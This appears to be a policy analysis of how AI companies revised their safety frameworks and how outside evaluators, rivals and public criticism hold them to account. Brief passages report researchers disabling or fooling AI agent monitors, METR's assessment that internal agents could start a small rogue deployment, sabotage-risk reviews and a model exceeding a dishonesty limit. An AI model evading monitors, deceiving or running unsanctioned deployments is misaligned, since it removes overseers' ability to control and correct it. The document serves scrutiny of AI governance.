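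Part of the commitment survived in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025). It still required the company to pause training in one situation, when a new model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. Its summary still presented the whole policy as a public promise to hold back dangerous models until Anthropic could keep the risks acceptable.

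The commitment also had an escape clause in a footnote, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also put serious effort into persuading the American government to act. Williams and Freund say that many people still took the pause commitment to be binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

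Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, including many of the demanding safeguards the company had previously set for itself, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to these measures on its own. It kept the safeguards it already had and added the safety roadmap and the risk reports.

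Zhu counted 86 material changes in the rewrite. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. The announcement discussed the loss of the pause commitment at length but did not identify 27 of the other changes. For example, it did not say that the company had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund also noticed that the new policy omitted cyber operations without explanation, although Anthropic had been assessing them under the old one. That omission looks worse after a year in which AI models hacked other companies.

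### Was Anthropic right to drop the commitment?

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0.

Anthropic could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

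Governments had moved slowly too. Anthropic had hoped they would see the danger by the time models reached the higher thresholds and help impose safeguards on everyone.

A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. If Anthropic paused development to work on the problem, less careful companies could continue and determine how fast the field moves.

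Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also objected that the old rule put pressure on staff to find that models were safe. He doubted that a pause by one company would alert anyone to the danger. If the evidence was ambiguous, the public might think that Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He argued too that staff work better towards a hard target they can reach. The ASL-3 rules had pushed many departments to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks, whereas the next level seemed too remote to create the same urgency.

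Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They describe Anthropic as having had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and rely on the escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something else. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

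They still see several drawbacks. Under the old rule, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a scandal, but a report of high risk will not provoke the same reaction. A pause would also have been a believable warning, because it would have cost Anthropic money. Other companies might now weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. And if the problem is that no company can afford to stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

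The argument from honesty is a good one, because a promise that a company does not expect to keep is worse than useless to a government deciding whether it needs a law. But honesty did not require Anthropic to drop the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic says in its own policy that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals press ahead, "has not yet arisen". The escape clause already covered that situation, and Anthropic could have made the clause more prominent. To use it, Anthropic would have had to tell the American government that a rival was being reckless.

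Version 3.0 keeps a little of this. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing its rivals, its risk report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. But the public may wait up to six months for that report, and the company can redact it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with three narrower promises. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. All three were still in version 3.4, which Anthropic listed as its current policy on 2 December 2026.

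- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every close competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay its own models until it does.
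- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

These promises leave a large gap. Suppose that Anthropic has two close competitors, one careful and one reckless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead. The second does not apply either, because it requires all the close competitors to be careful. Anthropic therefore does not have to delay in the kind of race that worries it most. The company says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and since version 3.1 the policy has stated that Anthropic is free to do so.

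Anthropic also has to judge what its competitors are building, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. An outsider would need to know even more to show that the company had broken one of these promises.

The definition of "highly capable" is uncertain too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had stated in a system card that its newest released model did not appear to have met the threshold. Under the policy, a trend across many models can meet the threshold, but the promises to delay apply to a particular model. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold without yet having a model that the promises cover, although the first promise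 extends to one that it "will imminently develop".

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had nevertheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is some evidence for the defenders of version 3.0, who had said that dropping the commitment did not mean racing ahead regardless. The pause does not replace the commitment, which covered training as well as release. If the pause is voluntary, Anthropic's policy also doesn't determine when it may end. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Since February, Anthropic's policy has relied much more on the company's willingness to do so.

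In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction will not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

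These conditions make the clause less dangerous than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop 60. OpenAI could not drop to 50, but it might be able to justify 70. The least careful company would then influence how well everyone else's customers are protected. However, OpenAI would have to announce the reduction, which would give critics something definite to question.

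Zhu found a looser version at Google DeepMind. Since September 2025, its framework has let the company consider how much risk its model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on a release. The previous framework had no such provision.

OpenAI begins with strict requirements and may relax them if a rival behaves badly. Anthropic used to do the same, but as Williams and Freund point out, it now begins with modest commitments and adds to them if it has a clear lead or its rivals behave well. When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, OpenAI's strict requirements therefore remain in force, while Anthropic's additional commitments do not take effect.

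### How other companies changed their frameworks

The table compares the revisions Zhu traced. "Weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved elsewhere. For every company except Anthropic, the newest version in the table was its latest as of September 2026.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
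| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account |

OpenAI listed its new clause about rivals among twelve numbered changes. But it did not mention that it had replaced a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing with a weaker clause that leaves outside evaluation to its discretion. It also left out of the list a new footnote under which smaller or modified copies of a model below the High threshold will not usually need extra safeguards.

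Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 of its framework removed the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates". Its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Version 3.1 strengthened more commitments than it weakened, and Google DeepMind announced eight of the ten strengthenings. But it did not fully announce any of the 23 weakenings across the two revisions.

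**Meta** changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and included this in its list of changes. The new label sounds much weaker than the rule, because Meta must still reduce the risk to a moderate level before release. Under the old rule, it also had to work towards that level. The revision also added 57 commitments, far more than any other single revision.

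In August 2025, **xAI** weakened its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. In June 2026, it replaced the numerical limit on dishonesty that its coding model had exceeded the year before. It published no explanation of either change.

### Telling learning from retreat

A weaker rule can be a better one, so the fact that a company weakened a rule doesn't show whether it has learned something or is backing out of a promise. Four questions help distinguish the two.

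When a company changes a promise, its reason should identify what was wrong with the old rule and, ideally, give the evidence. A reason like "the world has changed" is too general, because it could justify almost any change. In 2024, Anthropic explained that testing every three months had made its teams rush instead of improving their methods. That reason is specific and plausible, although the company had just missed one of the three-month deadlines.

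**Did the company list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the promise?** Readers can't assess the reason for a change they don't know about. Zhu recommends making such a list compulsory. A redline is a good start, but someone still has to work out which edits matter.

A company that relaxes a rule shortly before the rule would block a release invites suspicion. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, because companies often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. A company that finds a flaw then could follow the old rule for the current model and apply the new one to the next.

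When a company replaces a safeguard, the new one should address the same danger as the old one. A report can inform the public about a risky model, but it doesn't replace a promise to withhold the model, because it can't keep the model off the market.

Anthropic's version 2.2 does well on the first two questions and badly on the others. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic published a redline and argued that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. That reasoning may be right, but the company lowered the standard just as it came due and offered no substitute for what it removed.

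Anthropic gave detailed reasons for version 3.0 but an incomplete list of its changes. The timing was fairly good, since the company acted before the old rule had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Version 3.0 was still a retreat on the pause itself, and the substitutes are real but weaker. For example, Anthropic completed a roadmap goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had built an automated system to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. That should make its models safer, but missing the goal would not have required the company to delay a model.

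The hardest case is the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has revised twice since February. On 8 July 2026, it ruled out an interpretation that would have made the threshold easier to reach. The threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, one week later. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved thought the models had not. Despite the awkward date, the change looks more like learning than an attempt to avoid the label, because Anthropic explained it, published a redline and declared the threshold met four months later.

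xAI's removal of its honesty limit is the clearest retreat of the four. The company may have had a good reason, since one test score is a crude way to decide whether a model is safe to release. But it gave no reason and no list of changes, and it replaced a number that anyone could check with a general standard that xAI applies itself.

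## Do outside evaluators and rival companies get results?

xAI now decides for itself whether a model meets its general standard of acceptable risk. Readers would have more reason to trust that decision if somebody outside the company had checked it. Specialist evaluators and rival AI companies both have the skills to do this, but they need access to the evidence, freedom to publish, and somebody who will act on what they find.

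### Three kinds of review

Suppose Larkfield has kept its limit of two successes in 100 attempts to plan a biological attack, and reports that its new model helped in only one. Outsiders could do three different things:

- **Test the model** by making their own attempts and counting how many succeed.
- **Check the risk assessment** by reading Larkfield's safety report, ideally including the unpublished parts, and asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion.
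- **Check compliance** by finding out whether Larkfield ran the promised tests before the release, and whether the right people approved it.

If Larkfield's limit is far too generous, a compliance reviewer will find nothing wrong with the release of a dangerous model. For this reason, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which ask whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which ask whether the framework itself is good enough.

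| | Testing a model | Checking a risk assessment | Checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | Nobody needs to for a released model; the company does for an unreleased one | The company, for anything unpublished | The company |
| Who controls publication? | The tester of a released model; otherwise the company can often review and redact | The company can usually redact, and sometimes veto | Whoever the contract names |
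| Who can require a response? | Usually nobody outside the company | The company's executives and board | The company's executives and board |

The company therefore controls most of the process unless a law requires otherwise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluators who had no existing relationship with a company struggled to get access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records arrangements in which evaluators may publish their work after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted it, and others in which the company summarises the findings itself.

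Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial exception because it can request an outside review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. Anthropic, however, arranged for METR to review parts of that report.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published at Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

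The researchers classed 211 of those findings as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might reveal a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A company counts as having responded only if it took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It must also have documented the step publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

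Suppose an evaluator emails Larkfield about a trick that gets past its filters, and the engineers fix the problem overnight. The study counts no response if Larkfield tells nobody about the fix, or if it announces the fix without crediting the evaluator. Some companies may keep quiet about their fixes for security reasons.

The 86% is therefore closer to an upper bound on how often companies ignored serious findings than to an estimate, and nobody knows how much lower the true rate is. It is better evidence of whether companies respond than of whether they change their conduct. Even if a company fully fixes a problem in private, the evaluator, customers and other researchers remain unsure whether the danger is gone.

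Of the 179 findings, 25 (14%) received a response that met the definition. This is the best available count of cases in which a company publicly connected a fix to an outsider's work, though some of those companies might have made the same fix anyway.

Governments rarely forced companies to respond. Over those three and a half years, the researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

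The researchers want formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, like those in food safety, transport and finance. The recommendation is unsurprising, since Casper had already co-written a proposal for auditing AI companies. But it follows reasonably well from the counts, because requiring companies to reply publicly would at least show which findings they had fixed.

### What METR got from reviewing Anthropic

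METR's reviews of Anthropic show more of how an evaluator and a company interact, because METR usually publishes the terms of its access along with its findings.

The first of these was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. METR thought the exercise was a good step towards proper outside scrutiny, but warned that the review's methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

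Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both and described the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. This gives readers an unusually good record of a company revising its account during an outside review.

#### A conclusion without enough evidence

METR's sharpest review, published in May, was of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

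The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated the whole job.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

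METR published its original review together with an updated one, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and recommended that readers use the original. This was a sensible precaution, since a company could otherwise fix its argument during the review and leave the public thinking that nothing had been wrong.

The exchange comes close to the discussion stage in Bovens's account of accountability. METR received an explanation, criticized it and expected a better one. But most of the criticism was about the evidence in a report, so a full response would have improved the report without necessarily making any model safer.

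#### Looking at four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored those models.

METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. It expected the risk to grow substantially in the following months.

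The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They could still remove or anonymise their own private information and, until they approved its use, could withdraw without anyone being told. Readers therefore can't rule out that another company took part, disliked the direction of the work and left.

METR disclosed how these terms affected its judgement. It said that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it reversed any to please a company. But readers would get little help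 in working out which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

Some of the most practical work happened outside these reports. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitors for AI agents with modest effort. The researcher had not hidden notes or brainstorming, and monitors that could read those would have caught the plan almost immediately. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Companies have obvious reasons both to fix such weaknesses and to keep the fixes private.

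#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 mattered because the company's threshold for automated research depends on progress doubling in speed.

The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

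Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a report of its central estimate, but it hid how close the company was to its own threshold, and nobody without the private version could have noticed. In the same review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but objected to how confidently the company had placed itself below the threshold.

#### The November assessment

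METR read the private report as part of a much larger project. A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

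Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern about a report on how to improve AI quickly, but removing the evidence means that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

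| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information | Withhold its private information, or leave silently before approving its use |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact; it redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration | Extensive internal data, the private risk report and interviews | Redact private information; it removed most of the key evidence |

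The middle row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers made minor edits after hearing from Anthropic but did not change any conclusions. Anthropic had more power over that review than over the November assessment, yet the public lost far less information. The sensitivity of the evidence seems to have mattered more than the wording of the agreement.

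On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive information, as EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

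#### Did METR change Anthropic's mind?

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. The timing suggests that the assessment may have prompted the disclosure, but doesn't prove it.

But Anthropic's securities filing cited the company's overall progress and expected future models, not what it had observed from current ones. The company had also been moving in this direction already. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a version of the filing from earlier in the week of METR's publication said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

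METR could still have influenced the decision in private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that METR's pilot assessments gave companies the full findings before publication, and METR had been measuring the overall rate of progress. But Anthropic had its own data on this, as well as lawyers deciding what to tell investors. Without dated internal records, the order of events can't show which of these influenced the decision.

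The assessment helped outsiders challenge Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Cotra concluded on 6 November, based on the public version and Anthropic's policy, that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

### Can rivals check each other?

Rival companies know how to test a frontier model and have comparable models of their own. They also have a motive to look hard for faults, but that motive makes their findings easy to dismiss and gives the company under review a reason to guard its secrets.

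In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while o3, a model designed for longer reasoning, generally behaved well. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

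The exercise showed that competitors can publish criticism of each other without a lawsuit or a public quarrel. It did not test whether either company complied with its framework. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, its next major model, but it had released GPT-5 before the results came out and would have wanted to fix such faults anyway. There is no good evidence that the rival's findings caused the improvements.

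The Frontier Model Forum is a more permanent arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work together on the safety of frontier models, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) explains how outsiders can check two stages of a company's risk assessment: whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and whether the safeguards against them work.

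The report describes its members' practices for using outside assessments "where appropriate". This can help a company that has never hired an evaluator learn good methods from one that has. But describing good practice doesn't show whether a particular member followed it. American nuclear operators, by contrast, send teams to inspect one another's plants.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a stronger body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted an American-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Elon Musk separately called for the leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models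 before release.

The proposal may turn out to be weaker than the comparison with stockbrokers suggests. The financial regulator has legal backing, and a broker can't resign from it and carry on as before. If an AI company could leave a voluntary body after failing a test, the other companies could do little more than embarrass it. They might also be reluctant to set a strict standard that their own next model could fail.

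Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools Bogen listed include measurement standards, ways to report failures to the people they affect, and a duty to fix those failures.

### What would a compliance review involve?

Most of METR's work has concerned models and risk assessments. A compliance review would check whether the company did what its framework required, a narrower question that came up repeatedly in the disputes over xAI, OpenAI and Google.

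Homewood and colleagues describe several versions of such a review. These are the lightest and the most thorough:

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with specialist experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Those documents, internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
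| Method | Apply the framework as written | Turn it into a detailed list of controls and check each one |
| Public disclosure | The fact that a review took place | A summary report |
| If the company has not complied | No delay to its plans | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every twelve months |

The minimalist version would be of little use to an outsider. Larkfield could announce that an accounting firm had reviewed it without disclosing that the firm had found six breaches. The signatories of the White House accord have until the end of December 2026 to hire outside auditors, but the deadline doesn't determine how thorough those auditors must be.

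A thorough review might have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The reviewer could have asked OpenAI's staff how they had understood the rule on misalignment safeguards before the release, and looked for records from that time. Staff may also tell a reviewer things they have not told senior managers. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields suggesting that this happens, and that employees do better work when they expect an audit. They infer that reviews are likely to increase compliance with safety frameworks, though they have no trial showing this.

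Reviews also bring costs:

- **Security.** A reviewer who sees private systems becomes another target for thieves. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR itself reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.
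- **Time and money.** The company pays fees and loses the time of managers, lawyers and engineers. A small developer may not be able to afford this.
- **False reassurance.** A favourable review can be wrong, and employees who know that a reviewer will read their messages may stop writing down their doubts.

Companies can reduce the security risk of outside review by recording which files reviewers open, limiting what each person can see and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Banks and cloud companies already let private reviewers examine their security, so the need for confidentiality doesn't justify refusing a review, though it does require designing one carefully.

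### From single reviews to an auditing profession

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits, in which auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practices. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

One proposal defines four levels of assurance that show how far an auditor has had to take the company's word. The first matches the best current practice. The second would require more private information and less reliance on the company's statements, and the proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

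These levels would help readers understand what a clean audit means. If an evaluator tested one model through the interface customers use, a good result is little evidence that the company monitors its internal agents. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, which would matter a great deal in this industry because a report from July can be out of date by September.

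The proposal needs far more trained auditors than exist. It would also need somebody to check them, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation. Several people who wrote the two proposals work for METR and other organisations that carry out or promote such assessments. They know the practical difficulties well, but their field would also grow if companies accepted their advice.

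### Reviewers who need the company

An evaluator can depend on a company for money or for access. METR has largely avoided depending on companies for money, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to access Anthropic's internal models.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The evaluators are meant to verify, among other things, that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture while also saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

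Less than a month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture does not seem to meet that standard if Anthropic pays for the work. *FLARE-AI*, a 2026 paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, would classify such paid work as second-party evaluation and reserve "third-party" for evaluators independent of the company. Still, company-paid auditors are normal in finance, and excluding all company-paid evaluators would leave very few people to do the work.

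Evaluators can be distrusted for their perceived views as well as over money and access. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator could be entirely independent of Anthropic and still fail to convince an official who thinks the whole field exaggerates the danger.

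Several changes would make reviewers less dependent on companies' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sending the full findings to an oversight body as well as to the company, so that the oversight body would know what the public version had left out.

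*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses agreements that would let a company back out and block the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. This would be an easy improvement on the silent exit in METR's pilot, because journalists and customers could at least ask why there was no report.

None of these measures gives an evaluator the right to enter a company that refuses. That would probably take a law. OpenAI has backed a proposal in Congress to require frontier developers to have embedded evaluators.

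### How outside and rival review do on the three-part test

Some companies have responded to outside evaluators. Anthropic gave METR private evidence and revised at least one report while METR was reviewing it, a more serious exchange than the public usually gets. But companies gave no adequate public response to 154 of the 179 significant findings in the Belfer Center's study. A company can also usually end an exchange with an evaluator by withdrawing access.

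There is some evidence that companies changed their conduct, but it is limited. They publicly attributed specific fixes to outsiders in up to 25 of those cases, and they may have made other fixes privately. METR's best-documented effects on Anthropic are on what the company wrote about its risks. There is no good evidence that METR caused Anthropic to declare that its threshold had been met, or that testing by a rival caused OpenAI to improve its models.

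Neither kind of review has clearly led to losses for a company that broke a promise. Companies spend money and staff time on evaluators, but they do so whether or not the evaluators find anything wrong. METR can publish an unfavourable conclusion, and a rival can publish an embarrassing test result, but the company would lose something only if customers, investors, regulators or the public reacted.

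## Does public criticism change what companies do?

People outside an AI company usually have no contract with it and no right to inspect its models, but they can complain in public. A complaint has an effect only if several conditions are met. If Larkfield promises a safety report with every new model, the promise must be visible and clear enough for people to recognise a breach. Somebody has to notice that a report is missing. The complaint then has to reach an audience whose opinion matters to Larkfield, such as engineers it hopes to hire or ministers drafting a law. Finally, Larkfield has to decide that responding is better than staying silent.

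Companies often find it easier to stay silent than to respond to public criticism. Journalists move on to other stories, and a new model may replace the disputed one before critics have organised a campaign. Criticism therefore probably works best when the problem is easy to fix and the audience is important to the company.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing safety report

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card or any other report on its safety tests. It had promised in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in assessing them.

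Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into full production. But TIME points out that Google had by then offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. Fortune (2025) asked whether government testers in Britain or America had seen the model, and Google did not answer directly.

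The information came out in stages:

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | 22 | A short model card that did not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | 34 | A 17-page version with test results, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them |
| Late June | About 90 | A longer technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | The names of some outside testers, in a reply to journalists |

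Google made its last disclosure in response to an open letter from about 60 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. The campaign group PauseAI organised the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust". They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which outsiders tested each model and when.

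Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that the testers included the UK AI Security Institute and the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it. That admission was probably the most useful result of the letter, because it meant that the British government's testers could not have influenced the decision to release.

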